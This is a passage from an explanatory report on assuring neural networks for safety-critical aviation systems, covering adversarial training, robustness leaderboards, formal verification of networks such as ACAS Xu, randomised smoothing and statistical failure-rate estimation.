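In this formula, θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training input, y for its correct label and δ for the alteration. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging alteration within the limit, and the minimum outside represents the developer's problem of finding weights for which even that alteration does little harm.

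In practice the two alternate:

1. Take a training image and add a small random change within the limit.
2. For each value in the image, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction, and trim any total change that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

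In the two-input example with ε = 0.2, the attack changes (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.2). The score falls to −0.1 and the label becomes wrong, so training would change the weights. The alternative classifier x₁ + x₂ − 1 still gives 0.6 at its worst-case input, (0.8, 0.8).

The repeated attacks add a lot of computation to training. Bartoldson and colleagues, who used ten steps of 2/255 each, put the computation for a training iteration at nine times the usual amount. Training on random noise takes less computation but hardly helps. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, an unprotected network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits. Networks trained with random noise misclassified 86% to 90%, and a network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

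Step 4 finds a damaging change, but it may not be the worst one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches found different changes with very similar losses. They concluded that methods of this type were unlikely to find a much worse change, but they could not rule out that a worse one existed.

### The best scores so far

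Researchers compare models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and that an attack cannot turn into errors. The usual attack is AutoAttack, a set of four methods, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench collects the results. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 186 models on four of its lists in July 2026. These are the leaders:

| Benchmark | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
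|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger photographs) | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Adversarial training works, but progress has been slow. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. With adversarial training, the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues reached 46% under attack, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024.

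Larger models and more data are unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from their training runs that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They put human performance at about the same level, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. Reaching that level with existing methods would take roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

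A robustness score means little unless the attack size is also reported. For one training method on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 44% at an attack size of 8/255, 19% at 16/255 and 7% at 32/255. A supplier could describe any of these figures as the robustness of its method.

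The scores are also upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that new attacks had broken each published defence within weeks. All four leaders in the table use *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024), a method applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. Its developers designed an attack against the method and tested it on a smaller network. Accuracy fell further than under the standard attack, but part of the method's benefit remained.

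These benchmarks use networks that researchers built for the purpose, but developers of practical vision systems often start from a large general model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text from a huge collection of both. Salvatore and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP. Images that it matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A string of meaningless letters gave a similar result. Training on far more varied data therefore does not seem to remove the problem by itself.

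### Weather, accents and new test sets

A high score under adversarial attack is weak evidence that a model can handle fog, which changes most of a picture by much more than 8/255. Engineers therefore have to test natural disturbances separately, and one way is to corrupt an existing test set. ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of this kind, contains copies of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and compression, each at five strengths. The result is an average over those corruptions, whereas adversarial testing is a search for the worst case.

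Researchers can also test robustness on newly collected data. Delseny and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of leading models dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, although nobody had attacked or corrupted the images. The researchers suspected that small differences in how people had labelled the images caused the drop. For certification, this is probably more worrying than the adversarial results, because data from a new airport or hospital will differ from the training data more than a carefully rebuilt test set does.

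Galibert and colleagues distinguish five levels of image disturbance: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. For a runway camera, a pixel disturbance could be dirt on the lens, a domain disturbance a landscape under snow, an object disturbance an unfamiliar vehicle, a scene disturbance a familiar vehicle in an odd place, and a scenario disturbance a dangerous sequence of movements. Engineers can take recorded data and add the disturbances expected in the operational design domain. This works well for dirt and blur but is much harder for an unfamiliar vehicle, because somebody has to think of it first.

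The project also worked with real aviation functions. One transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target word error rate of 10% regardless of background noise, fast speech, or French and Chinese accents. Another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, taken indoors and outdoors in varying light, with a target accuracy of 95%. Galibert and colleagues ask what such a figure means if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. If one photograph in 20 was taken at dusk and the model fails on all of those but no others, it still scores 95%.

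### Reading a passed test

When a model passes an adversarial test on an image, the tester's attacks found no harmful change to that image under the chosen distance measure and size limit. Other attacks, larger changes or other images could still cause an error. An assessor also cannot use the score as a failure rate in a safety analysis. A robust accuracy of 62% does not mean that the model will fail on 38% of images in service, because robust accuracy is measured with every image under attack. Even a model that scores 100% could fail in service, for example in fog.

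A robust model may also categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet models on 1,008 images, generated so that two of the models confidently gave different labels, such as lion and racing car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model's label matched their choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas a person's choice matched the majority of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time.

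The first of these results is unsurprising. Whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two models had chosen it too, so the average over the four models had to be close to 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four was noticeably closer to human judgement than the others. A fairer comparison uses another 17 robust models that played no part in generating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images are artificial and deliberately difficult, so the gap may be different for ordinary photographs. But an assessor cannot take a good robustness score as evidence that the model has learned what a lion is.

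Galibert and colleagues recommend combining several methods because each leaves different gaps. Field trials and benchmarks are practical, but they depend on expert judgement and give less confidence, so they may suit functions of low criticality. Statistical tests give measured results but can only sample the vast number of possible inputs. Formal methods can cover every input in a region, but the regions are usually small, and large networks are difficult to handle.

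## Proving that a network is robust

Even if every known attack on a network fails, a better one might succeed. Formal verification can rule that out for a chosen set of inputs with a mathematical proof. A program called a verifier takes the trained network, a region of inputs, and a property that the output must have everywhere in the region. For local robustness, the region contains every image within a distance ε of a given photograph, and the property is that the label stays the same.

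The verifier searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it times out before doing either, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

### Bounds for a very small network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to verify on paper:

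h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

output = h₁ − 0.5h₂

Many modern networks use the function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, as their non-linear step. It leaves positive numbers unchanged (the unit is on) and turns negative ones into zero (the unit is off). Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the engineer has to prove that the output is always negative.

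The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and so does h₁.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and so does h₂.
3. The output is at least 0.3 − 0.5 × 1.7 = −0.55 and at most 0.7 − 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.05.

The upper bound is above zero, so the proof fails. But no input in the region gives an output of 0.05, because h₁ would have to be 0.7, which requires x₁ = 1.1, and h₂ would have to be 1.3, which requires x₁ = 0.9. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same inputs. The bounds are still valid, because every true output lies between them, but they are loose. In a deep network they usually get looser with every layer.

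Linear bound propagation tracks the dependence by writing the bounds as formulas in the inputs. Both units are on throughout this region, so h₁ is x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is x₁ + x₂. The output is therefore 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂, which lies between −0.45 and −0.05. That proves the property, and the bounds are exact.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Things get harder when a unit is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Let x₁ range from 0 to 1.1 and x₂ from 0.4 to 1. Now x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 0.7, and no single linear formula equals h₁. The verifier can still use a straight line that lies on or above the bent graph of the ReLU:

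h₁ ≤ (0.7/1.7) × (x₁ − x₂ + 1)

With this line in place of h₁, the output is at most about 0.047. Interval arithmetic gives 0.5 for the same region, so the linear bound is far tighter, but it is still above zero.

Branch and bound solves the problem by treating the two states of the unit separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, the unit is on and the output is 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂, which is at most −0.05. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the unit is off and the output is −0.5(x₁ + x₂), which is at most −0.2. The output is negative in both cases, so the property holds everywhere.

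In a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for each case and splits again any case that the bounds don't settle. It can also cut the input region into smaller pieces. Each split can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 units that switch could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ of them, a number with 91 digits. Verification is therefore feasible only if the bounds are tight enough to settle most cases early.

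### The collision-avoidance networks

The field's best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers found that 45 small neural networks of 300 units each could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

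Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use.

Earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also accepts values between the tested ones, and could give bad advice for them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a verifier that could cover the whole range of values.

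Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that can break the ReLU rule at first. It then repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its bounds, or a pair that breaks the rule, and corrects it. After five corrections to the same pair, it splits the problem on that unit. Often it had to split on only about a tenth of the units. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in one test, the slowest in 93 seconds, while two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none within the limit of four hours per query.

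The team then checked ten properties:

| Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | All proved |
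| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proof |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |
| Three further checks for consistent advice | Varies | 1 for each | All proved |

The decided queries took about ten days of computing in total. The 35 counterexamples were harmless. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the team accepted this behaviour, so the property had been too strict. The other counterexample was a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

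Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points, with five distances for each. At one point, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a harmful change of at most 0.05, but ten minutes to prove that none existed within 0.025. At another, the proof for a distance of 0.1 took four hours. They defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of a network on every pair of nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

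The ten properties do not include a guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Whether they collide depends on how both aircraft move after the network gives its advice, so a proof of that guarantee would have to model their motion as well as the network. Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

### From days to minutes

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results from July 2026 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

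The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, now with 186 queries because the first four properties apply to all 45 networks. Three tools decided all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47. In 2017, a single query on these networks could take a day or more, though newer hardware accounts for some of the speedup.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, won overall. The team had won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*), and it won again in 2025. The tool combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the bounds. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook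 University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

The 94% share is less impressive than it sounds, because participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones count. Difficulty also depends less on network size than one might expect. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN decided all 18 queries about it, 17 of them with a proof. Some queries allowed changes to only a single pixel, others to the whole image.

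In the same year, the best tool proved only 125 of 200 queries about two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with fewer than 80,000 weights each. These queries allowed every value in the image to change by up to 1/255, and the benchmark's organisers had removed the easy ones. Good linear bounds are also harder to find for transformers because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. Levy and Perl put the limit of exact verification at a few thousand neurons. VGG-16 is far beyond that limit, but the results for it cover only 18 selected regions.

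Researchers usually summarise proofs about many images as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within the limit alters the label. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six networks that its creator describes as state of the art in this respect. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

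| Images and largest change per value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
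| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard kept an accuracy of 75.28% under attack at 8/255, more than twice the certified 35.49%, but the two figures belong to different networks. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy may underestimate it because a verifier can run out of time. The networks in the table were also trained to keep their interval bounds tight, which makes proofs easier but leaves them with a much lower ordinary accuracy.

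Timeouts can reverse a comparison. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if the verifier had proved robustness in every case that timed out, the wide network would have reached 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. When an assessor compares two suppliers on certified accuracy, the result may partly reflect how easy their networks are to analyse.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

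Branch and bound can take minutes for a single image. Designers can avoid the search by building a network whose scores cannot change quickly anywhere. A function f has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

The output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, with both changes measured as Euclidean distances. If a network has one score, whose sign decides the label, the label cannot change until the score reaches zero. The certified radius, the distance within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same, is therefore the size of the score divided by L. For the linear classifier 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 from the previous section, the score at (1, 1) is 0.5 and L is 2.236, which gives the same radius of 0.224 as before.

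With several classes, the quantity that matters is the margin m, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. One score can fall while the other rises, so the gap can shrink by up to √2 × L per unit of distance. This gives

R = m / (√2 × L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.8, the radius is about 0.57.

Engineers can find a constant for a whole network by multiplying the constants of its layers. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constant of a layer of weights is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the two-unit network above, the first layer stretches every vector by √2, or 1.414, and the last by at most √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.118. The product is 1.581. At the centre of the original region, (1, 0.5), the output is −0.25, so the radius is 0.25/1.581, or about 0.158. The corners of the region are 0.141 from the centre, so this calculation also proves that the output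 is negative throughout the region.

The product is rarely this accurate. Multiplying the constants assumes that the vector one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the constants small. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, and a margin of 0.8 then certifies a radius of less than 0.001. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore force every layer to have a constant of at most 1 during training. This restricts the functions the network can learn, but it also makes the network's gradients more useful for explanations.

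The certificate takes almost no extra computation, because a single run of the network gives the scores, the margin and hence the radius. This is an advantage for critical systems, which can compute a radius for every new input during operation. However, a large radius doesn't mean that the label is right. If the network confidently mistakes a taxiway for a runway, it will make the same mistake for every image within the radius.

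### Certificates from random noise

Both approaches described so far require knowledge of the weights. Levy and Perl see this as a serious obstacle for assessors, because suppliers of commercial models often keep the weights secret. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's answers. It turns any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label.

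The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each number in the input. If the most frequent label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, the certified radius of the new classifier is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because a normally distributed value has a 99% chance of being less than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

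The formula works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change suddenly. In the worst case, moving the input by a distance d lowers the leading label's share of the votes to Φ(2.326 − d/0.5), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. At a distance of 0.5 the label still gets 91% of the votes, and its share falls to 50% only at 1.16. The guarantee covers every change up to that length, even the most harmful one, so it is stronger than an estimate of how often random changes cause errors.

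A radius of 1.16 allows one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change from its minimum to its maximum. If all the values change by the same amount, each can change by only about five brightness levels. The certificate therefore does not cover the usual test limit of eight levels per value (8/255), even though 1.16 is a much larger number.

The exact probabilities are unknown, so engineers estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. If the classifier gives the same label to all 1,000 copies, p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies that all agree, the limit rises to 1.91. Because it relies on a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius.

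The guarantee also applies only to the new classifier, so an aircraft or car would have to run the network many times for each camera image. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 of the 256 brightness levels, which hides much of the picture. Weaker noise leaves the picture clearer but reduces the radius.

### What the proofs leave out

Faster tools will not make the exact problem easy in general, because Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but every known method needs an enormous search in the worst cases. A VNN-COMP benchmark shows why. It converts logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into small networks, each built so that an input with a certain output exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that handled every network quickly would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly. However,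 three tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark in 2025, so the worst case is a poor predictor of how hard a particular network will be to verify.

The small size of the regions is a bigger problem for certification. With a limit of 8/255, a region covers 17 of the 256 brightness levels for each value. Covering every possible CIFAR-10 image would take more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ such regions. Most of those images are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody has a formula that separates them from the realistic ones. Proofs about 10,000 test images therefore cover only 10,000 small regions, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them.

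Some benchmarks use changes that occur in the real world. One covers slight camera movements on indoor robots, and in 2026 the leading tools proved 93 of its 100 queries. However, these movements are shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than those a robot's camera makes between two frames.

Proofs can cover a whole operational design domain when the network has few inputs. Another benchmark contains controllers with two to six inputs, and the verifier must determine whether a safety condition holds in every state within stated bounds. Three tools decided all 12 queries in 2026, half with proofs and half with counterexamples. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how long a mechanical component will last. The properties to be checked include monotonicity, which means the estimate must move in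 the right direction when certain readings change. Seven tools decided all 62 queries. ACAS Xu also belongs to this group. In all these cases, engineers can write down what the network should do in terms of its inputs.

Requirements for camera-based systems usually can't be verified directly, because a verifier needs a formula for the region of inputs and for the property, and "detect pedestrians" contains neither. Local robustness avoids this problem by comparing an image with its neighbours, without defining a pedestrian. A more ambitious approach adds a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, the generator produces a picture from the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from that picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate is close enough to the true distance over a range of situations.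 In 2026 the best tools decided 20 of the 21 queries, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. The proofs are valid only for pictures that the generator can produce, so someone would still have to show that these resemble what the real camera records.

Even a complete proof may not apply to the program that runs on the aircraft. Most proofs treat numbers as if they had unlimited digits, but computers round after every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and started from fresh figures when it grew too large, but stated that this did not guarantee a correct result. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and not on another. The competition's organisers responded in 2026 by checking all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software. This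 makes the competition fair, but an aircraft will use different hardware and perhaps fewer digits. EASA separates the trained model from the inference model, so an applicant who has proved a property of the first still has to show that it holds for the second.

Verifiers also contain mistakes, like other programs. In 2025, the organisers included 50 queries with hidden counterexamples, so no correct proof was possible. Two tools still reported proofs, one for 12 of the queries and the other for 18. On an image benchmark that year, NNV, a tool that can use a probabilistic method for large networks, came first with 190 reported proofs. When the organisers allowed for a rounding error of one millionth in the counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs conflicted with counterexamples and it came last.

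An assessor who accepts a verifier's answer is also trusting the verifier to work correctly. To reduce this reliance, the verifier can write out its full proof so that a much simpler program can check each step. Researchers have built verifiers that do this, and Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require it.

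## Estimating failure rates and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Verifiers can rarely cover the whole domain of a camera-based function, so developers have to estimate its failure rate from a sample. Whether they can collect enough evidence depends mostly on how rare failures have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial has no influence on another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

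(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. One failure among the n trials raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Applied to aviation's failure classes, it gives these test times:

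| Class of failure | Tolerable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running day and night | 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |

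Testing alone is realistic up to about the major class, which is also EASA's initial limit for learned components. Even there it takes a lot of work, because developers who retrain the model after a failure have a new model and, strictly speaking, must restart testing from zero.

### Images, encounters and hours

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour. If the model gets all of them right, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 1 in 36,000 on its error rate, provided the pictures are independent trials. But they may all show one airport on one sunny afternoon, in which case they are closer to a single trial than to 108,000 independent ones.

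*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines how errors in successive images are related. EASA produced the report with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Some errors are isolated and disappear when a few pixels change, so the network will probably process the next image correctly. Others occur because the training data were sparse or the scene is hard to judge, and these tend to persist from one image to the next.

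How much a per-image error rate matters for safety depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a model misses another aircraft in 5% of images, and the system fails only if the model misses it in ten images in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing it in all ten images of a given run is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If all the misses come from the same few difficult encounters, the chance could be as high as 5%. Failures per image therefore can't be converted into failures per hour by multiplying by a fixed factor.

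Daedalean's design restricts the neural network to single images and leaves tracking over time to conventional software, which helps with isolated errors. However, the usual tracking methods assume that errors are uncorrelated and average out to zero. Cima and colleagues also point out that a good average over the whole domain can hide weak performance in part of it. Engineers therefore have to check the errors separately for different conditions.

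The trials must also include the conditions of real use in the proportions in which they occur. EASA reports that in its MLEAP project, a speech recogniser that Airbus had trained on recordings from a few French airports did very well on Airbus data and poorly on recordings from elsewhere. More test recordings from the same airports would not have revealed the problem. For the same project, Galibert and colleagues looked for tools that measure whether data are complete and representative. They found none that did so directly, and every method they tried needed careful expert interpretation.

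### What generalisation bounds add

The simplest generalisation bound uses test data. If a model has an error rate of e on n independent test examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This is a case of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from the true value. The guarantee described earlier, a gap of at most two percentage points with 99.9% confidence, requires about 8,600 test examples, but developers must not use those examples to choose the model. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully.

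A bound based on training data needs an extra term, because training has fitted the model to exactly those data. In a textbook version, H is the number of different models that training could have produced:

gap ≤ √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The MLEAP project's full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes networks for which this formula gives very different results. Each network for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, has about 13,000 weights and more than 13 million training examples. If each weight takes up 32 bits, H is 2 to the power of 416,000, and the gap is at most about 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. A network that finds dents in aircraft has 7 million weights and, according to EASA, 3,659 training images. The bound on its gap is 146. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this bound is true but useless, which researchers call vacuous.

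More refined bounds have the same difficulty. The project calculated four of them for three aviation models, first from the design and the amount of data alone and then again after training:

| Model | Weights | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent detector | 7 million | 2,250 to 1,609,964 | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech recogniser | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
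| ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

The bounds are useful only for ACAS Xu, where engineers need them least because the lookup table that the networks replace already covers the intended domain and exact verification works on networks of this size. Even with a tight bound on the average error, engineers would not know how often the advice is wrong. EASA notes that the scores of two pieces of advice may differ by only 1%, so small errors can change which advice the system gives.

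Bounds for large networks can be informative. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) cites examples from PAC-Bayes, a method that treats the trained network as a random draw from a range of possible networks. But the MLEAP team concluded that applying bounds in a simple way is not enough to guarantee generalisation. Galibert and colleagues recommend adding statistical tests, simulations of different scenarios and a close analysis of the errors.

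For most image models, then, an applicant who has to meet EASA's objective LM-04 will get more from a large, independent test set than from theory. Some of the project's functions are far from having one. The set of lightning-strike photographs contained only three test images. Even if the detector got all three right, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 63%. EASA puts the detector's performance at 41% for lightning strikes and 62% for dents, against a target of 95%.

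### A failure rate under random disturbance

Levy and Perl propose certifying models in two stages. In the first, an authority sets the missing risk figure and describes the disturbances within which the model must keep working, such as a certain amount of sensor noise. They argue that the risk figure cannot come from engineering because choosing it is a public decision, like setting a speed limit, about how many accidents to accept in return for a benefit.

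In the second stage, a statistical method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates the failure probability. It needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights. As Levy and Perl describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Take one input and create many randomly disturbed copies within the permitted limit.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
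3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, rescale them with a standard formula and test again.
4. Use the fitted normal curve to calculate how often the score would exceed a chosen threshold, which counts as a failure.

For example, suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal variable gets that high about once in a billion times. This is how a few thousand samples can produce such a small estimate.

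gRoMA extends RoMA to a whole category, such as "pedestrian". It draws images of that category at random, runs RoMA on each one the model classifies correctly, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Researchers compared RoMA with an exact count on the ACAS Xu networks. Their results differed by less than 1%, and RoMA took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. On slightly larger networks, the exact method did not finish within the 24-hour limit.

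The normality assumption often fails for language models when the disturbance consists of random typing errors. In two cases that researchers could count in full, the estimates were still close to the true robustness (94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). But Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost. They suggest narrowing the domain until the scores are normally distributed, or counting every case, which is feasible only for small domains.

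An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if the failure rate is about 5%, but it is enormous if the limit is one in a billion. Estimates of such rare failures depend on the shape of the curve far beyond the sampled scores. The logistic distribution is a symmetrical bell curve like the normal distribution, but with somewhat heavier tails. With the same average and standard deviation as in the example, it gives a failure rate of about 1 in 53,000, which is 19,000 times the normal distribution's estimate.

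The error margin in gRoMA is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl propose a limit of one failure in a billion for an automatic braking system and say that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance. For a margin that small and 99% confidence, that sample size is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a laboratory 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. The limit is also a rate per operating hour, while the method estimates a probability per disturbed image. Because gRoMA starts from correctly classified images, it leaves out pedestrians that the model misses without any disturbance.

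A failure rate under random disturbance also does not measure the worst case. For the linear image classifier from the section on robustness, random changes of eight brightness levels leave the score almost 29 standard deviations from the boundary, so RoMA would estimate a failure rate of practically zero. Yet a deliberate change of just over four levels per value can change the label. Levy and Perl state that their certificate excludes deliberate attacks. This exclusion is reasonable for lens scratches and sensor noise, but an assessor needs separate evidence wherever someone might want the system to fail.

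### Conformal prediction

The methods so far give one figure for a whole domain or category. During operation, it would be more useful to know which individual answers are doubtful. Most classifiers produce a confidence score for each label, but Cima and colleagues caution against reading it as a probability. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, although engineers can improve calibration after training by rescaling the scores.

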